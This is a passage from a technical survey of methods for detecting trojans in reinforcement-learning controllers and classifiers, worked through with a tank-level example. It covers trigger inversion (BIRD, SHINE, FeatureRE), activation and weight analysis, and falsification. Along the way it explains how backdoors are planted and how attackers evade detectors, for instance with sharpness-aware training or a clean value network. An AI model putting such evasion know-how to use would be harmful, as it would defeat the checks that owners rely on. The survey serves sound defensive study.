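False sensor readings can't distinguish the two candidates, because any controller will flood a tank if its level sensor always reports that the tank is nearly empty. If the simulator instead creates the real conditions and holds them in place, a threshold of −50% separates the low level (−23%) from the trigger (−93%). If it doesn't hold them, the cold inflow ends the trigger after ten seconds and the test doesn't reveal it. The real plant may behave the same way, but an attacker who could warm the inflow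 could make the trigger last longer.

To set the threshold, the inspector can train several clean controllers on a trusted simulator, run the same search on each, and use the worst score. With 20 such controllers, another clean one from the same process has a one in 21 chance of scoring worse, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%. The rate could be higher for a vendor's controllers.

### BIRD

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, use the change in return as their test but search in a different way. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a second network, the value network, to predict the return the policy will earn from a given state. When an attacker plants a trojan by rewarding bad actions in triggered states, the value network learns to predict high returns there. BIRD therefore searches for a perturbation Δ that raises the predicted return:

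maximise the average over states s of Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)), minus penalties,

where Q(s, a) is the predicted return after taking action a in state s.

The penalties reflect what triggers looked like in earlier attacks. One limits the total size of Δ, and the other limits differences between neighbouring pixels, because those triggers were solid patches. The second penalty has no meaning for the tank, because the order of inputs such as liquid temperature and supply pressure is arbitrary.

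BIRD draws each element of Δ from a beta distribution rescaled to the range −1 to 1, and a small network adjusts the distribution for each state. BIRD updates this network by sampling, as in the return search, and never by following gradients through the value network, since that could produce patterns that fool the value network without changing the agent's actions.

The inspector then runs the policy with and without Δ at every step and computes

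φ = (average return with Δ − average return without Δ) / η,

where η is the largest difference in return that the environment allows. A perturbation found in a clean policy should help the agent or do nothing much, so φ should be near zero or positive. For a trojaned policy, φ should be close to −1. Chen and colleagues flag a policy when φ is −0.9 or lower. They chose a strict cut-off to avoid false alarms, because they assume the inspector has no clean policies for setting one. A trojan that leaves the return close to normal would pass.

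The reasoning about clean policies is weaker for a controller like the tank's. Its value network would predict the best return when the level reads 0.5. A perturbation that made the level always read 0.5 would therefore score well in BIRD's search, but it would also stop the controller from correcting the real level, so the return could collapse even without a trojan. BIRD's size penalty discourages such a perturbation but doesn't rule it out.

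Chen and colleagues tested nine main scenarios, each with five trojaned and five clean policies. Four were Atari games and two were StarCraft team battles, all with discrete actions. Only the other three, two-player games between simulated robots in MuJoCo, had continuous actions. In these games, the trigger was a sequence of moves by the opponent. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of trojaned policies that were flagged with the share of flagged policies that were trojaned.

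| Scenario | Actions | F1 with return test | F1 with size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert (Atari) | Discrete | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| COMA (StarCraft) | Discrete | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (MuJoCo) | Continuous | 0.667 | 0.263 |

The score of 0.909 corresponds to catching all five trojaned policies with one false alarm. Flagging all ten policies would score 0.667, the same as BIRD's result on You-Shall-Not-Pass, so that result is poor evidence that BIRD works with continuous actions. The low score may be partly because this trojan does less damage. Its real trigger cut the agent's win rate from 52.8% to 16.5%, while the one in Breakout cut the average game score from 298 to 8.

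The last column is odd because Chen and colleagues say they tuned the size threshold carefully and report the best result, yet a threshold that flagged everything would have scored 0.667 in all three rows. The comparison probably understates the size test's performance.

On Space Invaders, BIRD still detected trojans well when the trigger changed shape or size or when the attacker poisoned more of the training data, with F1 scores from 0.833 to 1.0. The two adaptive attacks were less informative about detection. One used a trigger that moved and changed shape, but the attack barely worked, lowering the agent's average score only from 580 to 510, or to 445 in a version with a fixed target action. The other aimed to stop BIRD from removing a trojan, not from detecting it.

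A more obvious way to evade the detector is to supply a clean value network with a trojaned policy. A vendor may also not supply a value network, since the controller doesn't need one to run. Chen and colleagues discuss both cases in a supplement. Training a new value network on ordinary rollouts would not help the owner, because that network would contain no trace of the attacker's rewards. The trace is also missing when the attacker plants the trojan by editing weights, as Vyas and colleagues did.

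Even when BIRD detects a trojan, the trigger it reconstructs may be wrong in detail. After one StarCraft team was retrained against the reconstructed trigger, it won only 6.7% of games when the real trigger appeared. Resetting the most active neurons before retraining raised that to 90.7%. The reconstructed trigger evidently activated some of the same neurons as the real one, although the two patterns differed.

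### Searching in feature space

Some triggers have no small mask. For example, an image filter that changes the style of a photograph alters almost every pixel, so Neural Cleanse would reject it as too large. Wang and colleagues' FeatureRE instead looks for a compact pattern inside the network.

They split a classifier at its last convolutional layer, so that A turns an image into activations and B turns the activations into a class. In the trojaned networks they examined, some of the units in that layer took nearly the same values whenever the trigger was present, whatever else the image showed. FeatureRE searches for those units and for a way to activate them from a real image. It minimises

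L(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y),

where a = A(x) holds the activations for a clean image and m now selects internal units. A second network F, trained during the search, plays the part of the trigger by altering whole images. The pattern t is the average activation of the selected units on those altered images. Three constraints apply:

- F(x) must stay close to x.
- The selected units must vary little from one altered image to another.
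- The mask may cover only a small part of the layer, 5% by default.

If the result sends more than 80% of samples to the target class, FeatureRE flags the network.

It averaged 93% accuracy on image classifiers, using ten clean samples per class. Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which trained the network to mix the trojan's activations with ordinary ones. The attack reduced detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a buyer might notice.

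FeatureRE could be adapted to a controller by replacing the classification loss with the change in command and letting F alter readings within sensor limits. This is attractive because a hidden layer combines readings measured in different units, so a trigger that needs three readings at once might show up in only a few neurons. But FeatureRE loops over output classes, which a continuous controller doesn't have, and its published tests are all on images. A car controller with 181 neurons per layer may also be too small to keep the trojan's activations separate from the ordinary ones.

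### SHINE

In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) start from rollouts in which harm has already happened, instead of searching for an input that could cause it. They argue that owners often can't build the clean simulator that BIRD requires. For a self-driving car, the simulator would have to reproduce real roads and traffic.

SHINE first collects rollouts from the agent in service, some of them failures, and fits a model that predicts each rollout's total reward from a weighted combination of its time steps. In the failed rollouts, the steps with the largest weights are the likeliest to contain the trigger. Next, it looks for the few readings that explain the agent's actions at those steps. For continuous commands, this amounts to minimising

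‖π(o) − π(m ⊙ o)‖ + a penalty on the size of m,

so that the mask keeps as little of the observation as possible while the command stays the same. The average values of the kept readings form the reconstructed trigger. When the trigger is a series of moves by an opponent, SHINE averages a sequence of states instead. Finally, it retrains the agent to act properly when the trigger appears, with a constraint that keeps its ordinary behaviour close to the original.

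Multiplying by the mask sets every dropped reading to zero, which could give a badly wrong result for the tank. If SHINE dropped all six readings, the level reading would be zero and the valve would open fully, as it does under the trigger. SHINE could then fail to identify any reading as responsible. Replacing dropped readings with typical values would probably fix this. Yuan and colleagues use average pixels for a related problem, in which the trigger itself consists of zeros.

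They measured how closely each reconstructed trigger matched the real one, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Scenario | Actions | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Discrete | 0.268 | 0.936 | 0.998 |
| Breakout | Discrete | 0.296 | 0.962 | 0.997 |
| Space Invaders | Discrete | 0.217 | 0.927 | 0.998 |
| StarCraft | Discrete | 0.045 | 0.896 | 0.936 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | Continuous | – | – | 0.930 |
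| Sumo-Humans | Continuous | – | – | 0.973 |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | Continuous | – | – | 0.981 |

The dashes mark tests where the older methods can't run, according to Yuan and colleagues. SHINE's task is also easier than finding a trigger before anyone has used it. In Pong, 20 failed rollouts and 180 successful ones were enough for a match of 0.978. SHINE would help an owner whose tank has just overflowed, but not a buyer deciding whether to install the controller.

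The continuous tests are the same three two-player games that BIRD used, where the trigger is an opponent standing still for a few steps. They show that the explanation method can handle continuous commands, but none of them resembles a single controller with a trigger in its sensor readings. After retraining, the You-Shall-Not-Pass agent won 48.2% of games in an environment where the trigger kept appearing, up from 17.9%. Ordinary retraining in that environment reached only 27.8%.

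SHINE doesn't determine whether a controller is trojaned. Yuan and colleagues suggest applying it to any agent, since retraining reduced clean agents' performance little or not at all. On a single graphics card, finding the trigger took 12 hours and retraining took another five.

As with BIRD, the adaptive tests leave the main question open. A trigger that moved around the Pong screen might defeat SHINE's fixed mask, but Yuan and colleagues couldn't train an effective one. The one they trained lowered the agent's score by 30.3% when the attacker chose a target action and by 1.2% otherwise. They left to future work any attack on the explanation step itself, such as training a controller whose failures seem to come from the wrong readings.

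## Signs of a trojan in activations and weights

Trigger inversion fails if the search never comes near the trigger. An inspector who has the network file can also look for traces of the trojan in the network's activations or weights. The first such methods were for image classifiers and needed the training data and a class label for every image.

Controllers are harder to inspect this way because their activations vary smoothly with the plant's operating point, and some legitimate operating points are very rare. Suppose the staff empty the tank once a year to clean it, then let the controller refill it from a level of 0.05. The refill takes about 90 seconds, or three seconds in every million, and the valve is fully open for most of that time. The trojan gives the same command, and its trigger would be more common than the refill, at eight in a million, so a method that flags anything unusual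 will flag the refill too.

### Clustering and outlier scores

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, wrote for an owner who trains a classifier on data that an attacker may have poisoned. In one of their examples, the network labels a stop sign with a sticker "speed limit", the same label it gives a real speed-limit sign. It reaches that label for different reasons, so the activations in the last hidden layer should differ. The method has five steps:

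1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by class, and reduce each group's activations to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent combinations of units.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
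5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The fifth step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one cluster and then classify the removed examples with it. The retrained network mostly gave clean examples their existing label and poisoned examples the label of their original class. A test that takes less computation uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones 0.07 to 0.11, so Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

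On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters of the raw images.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example an outlier score instead. Let R(xᵢ) be the activations of a late layer for example xᵢ, and R̄ their average over the class. The method finds the direction v along which the activations vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix of differences from R̄, and computes

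τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

A group of poisoned examples far from the rest increases the data's spread in that direction, so v points roughly towards the group. The owner sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples expected, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples, and retrains the network. On small photographs, 250 poisoned examples were enough to plant a trojan that worked more than 90% of the time. After removal and retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

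Tran and colleagues also prove when this works. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned and neither the clean nor the poisoned activations have a variance above σ² in any direction. The scores separate the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where μ is a group's average activation. At 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At eight in a million, the share of observations in the tank's trigger region, they must be 866σ apart. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and Tran and colleagues made no effort to tighten the constant, but it shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as triggered examples become rarer.

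Even when many examples are poisoned, the attacker can choose ones that don't stand out. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested outlier scores on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. For most of the class pairs tested, none of the 135 images flagged in each set was poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) says activations also separate poorly when the trigger is a single altered pixel, although Tran and colleagues included single-pixel triggers in their tests, which were mostly successful.

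Clustering can also raise false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared silhouette scores for clean image sets with scores for sets that also contained triggered images. The scores overlapped heavily, and many of the highest came from clean sets.

### When the inspector has only the finished controller

The buyer of a controller needs substitutes for the training data and the class labels. Observations from rollouts can replace the data, but they may include no triggered readings, in which case there is no second group to find. Ranges of commands can replace the labels. For the tank, an inspector could cluster all the observations at which the valve was more than 90% open.

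Suppose a year of logs, with one observation a second, contains the refill and some triggered readings. This group would then have two clusters because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the same command has two different causes. At eight in a million, there would be about 250 triggered observations, compared with about 90 from the refill. An inspector who treated the smaller cluster as the poisoned one would therefore pick the refill. For a classifier, the retraining test would show which cluster was poisoned, but here the inspector has no training set to retrain on.

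Smooth variation also makes the silhouette threshold useless. If a clean controller's activations in one group are spread evenly along a line as outdoor temperature rises, k-means cuts the line in half, and the average silhouette score is about 0.63. That is nearly twice the highest score for any poisoned class in the 2018 tests, even though there is no second group. Real activations vary in more than one direction, which would lower the score, but the inspector would still need a new threshold for each controller.

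### Activations outside their usual range

Without triggered examples, an inspector can still record clean activations and flag departures from them. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, did this in LavaWorld, a grid world with discrete actions in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, which is in-distribution because lava squares are a normal part of the game. The clean agent and the trojaned one both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 rollouts without the trigger.

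They first checked whether each of the network's 256 units behaved differently when the trigger was in view than when the goal was. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the samples from both conditions together and tests whether one condition tends to rank higher. Dividing the U statistic by the number of pairs gives that unit's AUC. Some but not all units differed significantly (p < 0.05).

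This evidence is weaker than it may seem. With 3,682 goal samples and 3,219 trigger samples, even an AUC of 0.514 would be significant if the samples were independent. Without a correction for multiple tests, about 13 of 256 units would pass by chance. A clean network would probably also respond differently to a lava cross and a goal, because they look different.

The detector uses 10,000 clean rollouts to set a lower and an upper limit on each unit's activation, for example at the 2nd and 98th percentiles. It flags a rollout if the number of units outside their limits exceeds a threshold. The best version flagged 92% of triggered rollouts and 3% of clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.94. The paper gives the highest AUC as 0.96 in its introduction and 0.98 in its results.

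Vyas and colleagues fitted the limits without any triggered data, but they chose the best of 720 settings (nine pairs of limits, each with 80 thresholds) using rollouts that included the trigger. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose settings this way. The test also covered only one trojaned agent.

On the tank, this detector could raise alarms in ordinary weather and miss the trojan. Each unit is outside its limits 4% of the time by design. If 256 units varied independently, about ten would be outside their limits at any moment, and a threshold of 25 would give very few false alarms. But the units all depend on the same six readings. If most of them follow outdoor temperature, they will leave their limits together in the hottest 2% and coldest 2% of hours. The alarm would then sound for nearly an hour a day on average, and raising the threshold would hardly help.

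Each of the three trigger readings is unremarkable on its own, so only a unit that responds to their combination would go outside its limits. A trojan may need only a few such units, far fewer than 25.

The staff can reduce the false alarms by adding simulated refills, heatwaves and other known rare conditions to the clean samples. They can also compare activations only with those recorded at similar readings, so that a hot day is judged against other hot days. Both measures need a simulator or long logs, and neither covers a legitimate condition that nobody thought of.

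### Removing unusual directions from the readings

A defender can also use clean rollouts to filter the trigger out of the controller's input. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, compute the covariance matrix of the D readings in clean rollouts. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the readings along one direction, and the d directions with the most variance span what they call the safe subspace. The defender then projects every observation onto that subspace before passing it to the controller. This removes any trigger that lies entirely in the discarded directions, because the triggered and clean observations have the same projection.

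They prove a limit on how much return the filtered policy can lose compared with an optimal one, even while the attacker is using the trigger. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and a discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. With enough clean samples, the loss is very likely to be at most

L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε.

The first term comes from hiding genuine variation from the policy, and no amount of data removes it. The second, ε, comes from estimating the subspace from a limited sample. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε² and is larger when the gap between λ_d and λ_{d+1} is small.

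The theorem makes three assumptions:

- In clean operation, readings stay within a bound along the discarded directions, and extreme values are rare.
- The policy is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its action probabilities change by at most L times the change in the readings.
- The attacker adds triggers only in the discarded directions, and the triggered observations are not too large on average.

The theorem covers continuous readings but only discrete actions. If a controller outputs one exact command, the theorem's measure treats openings of 0.50 and 0.51 as completely different actions, so no finite L exists. Extending the theorem to continuous actions would require another assumption, for example that the return changes smoothly with the command.

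The bound is also loose. If γ is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. With L = 1, the theorem gives a useful guarantee only if the combined standard deviation of the discarded directions is below 0.01. A network that opens a valve sharply at the edge of a trigger band has a much larger L.

Bharti and colleagues tested projection on two Atari games. In Boxing, the policy read 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger was a nonzero value in a byte that is always zero in clean play. In Breakout, the trigger was a square patch near the top left of the play area. Projection restored the normal score in both games, using at most 24 clean samples in Boxing but thousands in Breakout, where each observation has 28,224 pixel values. Both triggers fit the third assumption well because they use parts of the input that hardly vary in clean play.

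That assumption fails for in-distribution triggers. Vyas and colleagues trained a Breakout agent with a different trigger, a tile missing from the wall. Tiles disappear throughout a normal game, so those pixels vary a lot and the projection keeps them. With this trigger, the filtered agent did no better than the unfiltered one, and changing the number of directions kept made little difference. The tank's trigger would also survive the projection, since all three of its readings vary in ordinary operation.

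Projection can cause a worse problem in control. A good controller holds the tank level near 0.5, so the level may be the reading that varies least. If its standard deviation is 0.01 and that of outdoor temperature is 0.2, the level has 1/400 of the temperature's variance. A defender who kept only the five directions with the most variance would discard the level almost entirely. The controller would then always receive a level near 0.5, and it would neither refill an empty tank nor stop a full one from overflowing. In their experiments, Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰, a rule that would preserve both the level and the trigger.

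Scaling every reading to the same variance would help to protect the level. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) does this for controllers in mobile-phone networks, which receive 160 continuous inputs (eight measurements over 20 time steps) and choose between two actions. Projection restored the full return against four kinds of attack. However, the researchers had removed from those triggers any part that lay inside the safe subspace, so the projection was almost bound to succeed.

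Uddin and colleagues' results for triggers that overlap normal variation are more useful. Recovery fell steadily as the share of the trigger outside the subspace shrank. An alarm based on the distance between each observation and its projection fell to chance accuracy, while a nonlinear classifier still separated triggered from clean observations perfectly. The information was in the readings, but a linear method couldn't use it. An inspector would probably need triggered examples to train such a classifier. The alarm also goes off for about 1% of clean observations, because its threshold was set at the 99th percentile of clean data. Observations from a once-a-year refill are likely to be among them.

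Projecting activations instead of readings has the same difficulty. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) tested this on an image classifier, using matched pairs of clean and triggered activations that a real defender wouldn't have. The projection worked mainly against simple patches, and three other kinds of trigger still succeeded 68% to 94% of the time.

### How each reading affects the command

The refill and the trojan are both rare, but they differ in which readings cause the policy to open the valve. The policy opens it during a refill because the level is low, while the trojan makes it respond to two temperatures and a pressure.

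*Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) looks for discrepancies in how a policy evaluates its observations when choosing an action. According to Vyas and colleagues, the method uses Jacobians, tables of the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, to examine how sensitive the predicted advantage is to each part of the observation. The advantage is how much better an action should be than the policy's average choice. Acharya and colleagues report that the method worked on environments and network architectures it had not been fitted to, though all the environments were TrojAI grid worlds with discrete actions.

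Derivatives of continuous commands are simple to compute and easier to interpret. The tank controller has one command and six readings, so its Jacobian has six entries at each observation. In the clean version, the entry for outdoor temperature is close to zero everywhere. Suppose that in the trojaned version, the valve command goes from 0.3 to 1 as outdoor temperature moves the last 0.05 towards its band, with the other two trigger readings already in theirs. The derivative over that interval averages 14.

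The inspector has to sample close enough to the trigger to see this. Of 10,000 evenly spread random observations, only about 17 would fall where the valve starts to respond, and ordinary logs might contain none from that region.

An engineer would have good reason to object to a derivative of 14 with respect to outdoor temperature, because the weather shouldn't move the valve that sharply. The engineer wouldn't have the same objection to the refill, because its large derivatives are with respect to the level. This judgement requires knowledge of the process, which a classifier trained on grid worlds lacks. It would also be harder at a plant with hundreds of readings, where a sharp response to an obscure pressure reading might be a sensible safety measure.

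### Weight statistics

Weight analysis doesn't require running the network. Raw weights are hard to compare between networks, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing the network's behaviour. A detector can instead use features that such swaps don't affect, such as the average squared weight in each layer, the largest weight, and the singular values of the weight matrix. A classifier then learns from labelled clean and trojaned networks which values tend to accompany a trojan.

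Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI detectors of this kind were fast and worked best on small networks when a set of reference models was available. The detectors became much less effective on large, complex networks because the trojan's traces were no longer statistically significant.

Averaging over all of a network's weights dilutes the signal of a trojan that changes only a few of them, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a trojan raises 100 weights by three standard deviations each, and the detector looks at the average of all N weights. The trojan moves that average by 300/N standard deviations, while chance alone moves it by about 1/√N, so the ratio of signal to noise is 300/√N. This ratio is about 1.7 for the 32,761 connections between two hidden layers of the smaller TrojAI car controllers, but 0.03 for a network with 100 million weights. Better features would improve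 both figures, but the signal would still be diluted in larger networks. Dilution matters less for industrial controllers, which can be very small.

*Angel or Demon* compared ordinary and trojaned training on nine control tasks, including simulated robots with continuous commands. Trojans noticeably enlarged a small number of weights in one hidden layer. The range of the overall weight magnitude widened by 99%. The range of the effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the network's internal representation uses, widened by 19%. A wider range doesn't give a detection rate, because most trojaned controllers could still have values that are normal for clean ones.

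The study also shows why reference controllers must match the suspect controller closely. It repeated the attacks with seven techniques that developers use to keep a network able to learn during long training. Six of them increased the weight magnitude of trojaned controllers, and only weight clipping, which caps every weight, reduced it. An honest vendor might use any of these techniques without telling the buyer. If the reference controllers were trained differently, a clean controller could look trojaned or a trojaned one could look clean.

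Weight analysis uses no observations, so a refill in the logs can't directly cause a false alarm. But the controller may have learned to refill the tank from a handful of training rollouts that started with the tank nearly empty. Rare legitimate behaviour like this may depend on a few large weights, as a trojan may.

### Sharpness of the loss landscape

*Angel or Demon* proposes another possible sign, the sharpness of the loss landscape. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and sharpness describes how quickly it rises when the weights change slightly. A common measure is

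max ℓ(w + u) − ℓ(w), over all changes u with ‖u‖ ≤ ρ,

where ℓ is the loss, w the weights and ρ a small radius. Trojans widened the range of sharpness by 635%, far more than they did for weight magnitude or effective rank. The explanation offered is that training must link a rare trigger to the attacker's command from a small number of examples, usually with large rewards, and this produces abrupt local changes in the gradient.

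The proposal is to track the sharpness of the loss during training and investigate sudden spikes or drops. Nobody has yet reported a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for it. It requires access to the training run, which an owner training a controller in someone else's simulator has but the buyer of a finished controller doesn't. The buyer could measure sharpness on clean rollouts, but these contain no triggered states, so the measurement might miss the part of the loss that the trojan made sharp.

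An attacker can also easily hide the sharpness that trojans cause by using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a published training method that seeks weights around which the loss is flat. SAM cut this sharpness to about 2% of its former value and made the trojans work better. When attackers added trojans to robot controllers that were already trained, SAM raised the average attack success rate from 18% to 33% and also improved performance on the normal task. A vendor's use of SAM would be weak evidence of a trojan, since honest developers use it too.

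*Angel or Demon* describes two unsolved problems. Sharpness varies too much between tasks for any single threshold to work, and its causes other than trojans are poorly understood. In the tank example, one such cause could be the reward function. If it penalizes overflows heavily and they are rare in training, a clean controller, like a trojaned one, has to learn from a few examples with extreme rewards. To measure how much sharpness this produces, the owner would have to train clean controllers for the same tank with the same reward function, which a vendor may not disclose.

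## Searching the closed loop for unsafe behaviour

An inspector can also ignore the network's internals and look for the harm that a trojan would cause. Control engineers had tools for this before anyone trained trojans into controllers. Some search the closed loop for a rollout that breaks a safety requirement, and others try to prove that no such rollout exists. Both kinds need a model of the plant and an exact definition of unsafe behaviour, but they don't need example trojans or clean networks for comparison.

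### Safety requirements as formulas

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a number, such as h < 0.9, where h is the tank level. Time operators specify when a statement must hold:

- G[0,300](h < 0.9) means that the level stays below 0.9 throughout the first 300 seconds (G stands for "globally").
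- F[0,100](h > 0.4) means that the level rises above 0.4 at some point in the first 100 seconds. A trojan that kept the valve shut during a refill would break this requirement.

Robustness measures how comfortably a rollout meets a requirement. It is positive when the rollout meets the requirement with room to spare and negative when the rollout breaks it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the standard definition, which builds the robustness ρ from minimums and maximums:

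- ρ(h < 0.9) = 0.9 − h
- ρ(φ and ψ) = min(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))
- ρ(φ or ψ) = max(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))
- ρ(G φ) = the lowest value of ρ(φ) over the time interval
- ρ(F φ) = the highest value of ρ(φ) over the time interval

If the tank level peaks at 0.52, the robustness of G[0,300](h < 0.9) is 0.38. If the tank fills completely, it is −0.1.

### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a rollout with negative robustness. The tool varies the starting state x₀ and an input signal u, which can include setpoints and disturbances such as the weather, and looks for

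min over x₀ and u of ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)),

where M is the simulator and φ the requirement. A signal has a value at every moment, so the tool usually chooses values at a few evenly spaced times and fills in the rest. With ten values each for supply pressure, outdoor temperature and the level setpoint, plus a starting level and liquid temperature, the tank search has 32 numbers to choose.

Simulated annealing changes these numbers at random and keeps changes that lower the robustness. It occasionally accepts a change that raises the robustness, to escape local minima. CMA-ES draws batches of candidates from a Gaussian distribution and moves the distribution towards the best ones. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next simulation. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains an agent to choose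 the inputs instead.

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools with random testing. Each tool had ten attempts to violate each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. One requirement was that a simulated car stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Random testing never found a violation. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, found one in all ten attempts, after 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, found one in the first simulation of every attempt.

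GLLMPro's prompts contained the original signal names. From the name "throttle", a language model can predict that holding the throttle down will make the car go too fast. Signal names would help much less in finding a trojan, because the name "outdoor temperature" gives no hint that 0.72 is dangerous.

Robustness can also mislead a search when the signals have different scales. Under another ARCH-COMP requirement, if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. If the engine peaks at 3,200 rpm, the robustness is at least 200 whether the car reaches a speed of 36 or 60, so the search gets no information about the speed. The tool ForeSee reduces this problem by not directly comparing the robustness values of different parts of a formula.

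### Why a narrow trigger defeats the search

Suppose the inspector looks for a rollout in which the tank level reaches 0.9. The simulator holds the liquid temperature, supply pressure and outdoor temperature constant, and each rollout starts at a level of 0.5.

| Liquid temperature | Supply pressure | Outdoor temperature | Peak level | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
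| 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

Robustness stays almost flat until all three trigger readings are in or very near their bands, even if two are already right. It therefore doesn't guide an optimiser towards the trigger, and the optimiser does little better than random search.

The search may even do worse, because the small differences that remain can lead it in the wrong direction. Higher supply pressure pushes more water through the same valve opening, so the level overshoots slightly more. The search will therefore tend to raise the pressure, away from the trigger's band at 0.31.

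The search will also tend to select high starting levels because they leave less room below the limit, and this could help. If the cold inflow cuts the trigger short, a rollout that starts at 0.5 looks harmless, but one that starts at 0.86 reaches 0.91 and breaks the requirement. Starting some rollouts close to the safety limit therefore makes sense, although the search still has to find the trigger.

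A search that finds no violation is weak evidence of safety. No tool with reported results on ARCH-COMP's steam condenser, which is controlled by a recurrent neural network, found a violation. One of these tools, Part-X, also estimates the share of possible inputs that would violate the requirement. For the version with restricted inputs, its upper limit on that share was 27 in a million, at 95% confidence. A trigger region as small as the tank's, at eight in a million, would fall below that limit.

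The limits may also be wrong. For a requirement about how long the car stays in second gear, Part-X found violations in all ten attempts but put the upper limit at zero. Random testing found a violation of the same requirement after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs violate it.

### Giving the search somewhere to look

An inspector can avoid relying on robustness by sending the plant to chosen states. Goyal and Duggirala (2020), in *NeuralExplorer*, train a neural network to predict how a rollout's starting state must change to move its later state by a given amount. They call this inverse sensitivity. If ξ(x, t) is the state at time t after starting from x, and rollouts from x₁ and x₂ reach different states, then

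Φ⁻¹(ξ(x₁, t), ξ(x₂, t) − ξ(x₁, t), t) = x₂ − x₁.

Each pair of recorded rollouts supplies training examples, and 30 to 50 rollouts were typically enough for training. To reach a target, the tool simulates a random rollout, measures how far it ends from the target, adjusts the starting state by the predicted amount and simulates again.

Goyal and Duggirala tested this on 14 systems with two to six state variables, two of which had neural controllers. On one of those two, a quadrotor, five corrections took 0.67 seconds and brought the rollout to an average distance of 0.004 to 0.04 from the target, depending on the target. With errors of this size, the search could still miss a band 0.02 wide, though the quadrotor's units differ from the tank's.

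The inspector still has to choose the targets. Covering three tank readings at intervals of 0.02 requires 125,000 targets, which would take about 23 hours at the speed of the quadrotor search. An inspector who doesn't know which three of the six readings matter would need 20 such searches, or about 19 days.

Analysing the network can provide better targets for the search. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) combines a temporal-logic falsifier with a separate analyser for the learned component, and demonstrates this on an automatic braking system that uses a neural network for perception. A similar division might suit trojan detection, with trigger inversion generating candidate readings and the falsifier checking whether the plant can reach them.

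### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows whole sets of states instead of individual rollouts. It computes an enclosure, a set that contains every state the closed loop could enter, and checks whether it overlaps the unsafe states. The basic procedure is:

1. Choose a box of starting states and disturbances, with a lower and an upper limit for each quantity.
2. Enclose the network's output over that box.
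3. Pass the box and the range of commands through the plant model for one control period, which gives a new enclosure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the time horizon.
5. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, split the starting box into smaller ones and run each again.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to do step 2. If a unit computes z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, the tool finds the highest possible z by using the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. It then applies the unit's activation function to both ends of z's range and moves on to the next layer.

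The bounds from interval arithmetic are safe but can be very loose. Suppose two units both output x, and the command is 0.3 plus the difference between them, so it is always 0.3. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.7 to 1.3 because it treats the two outputs as independent.

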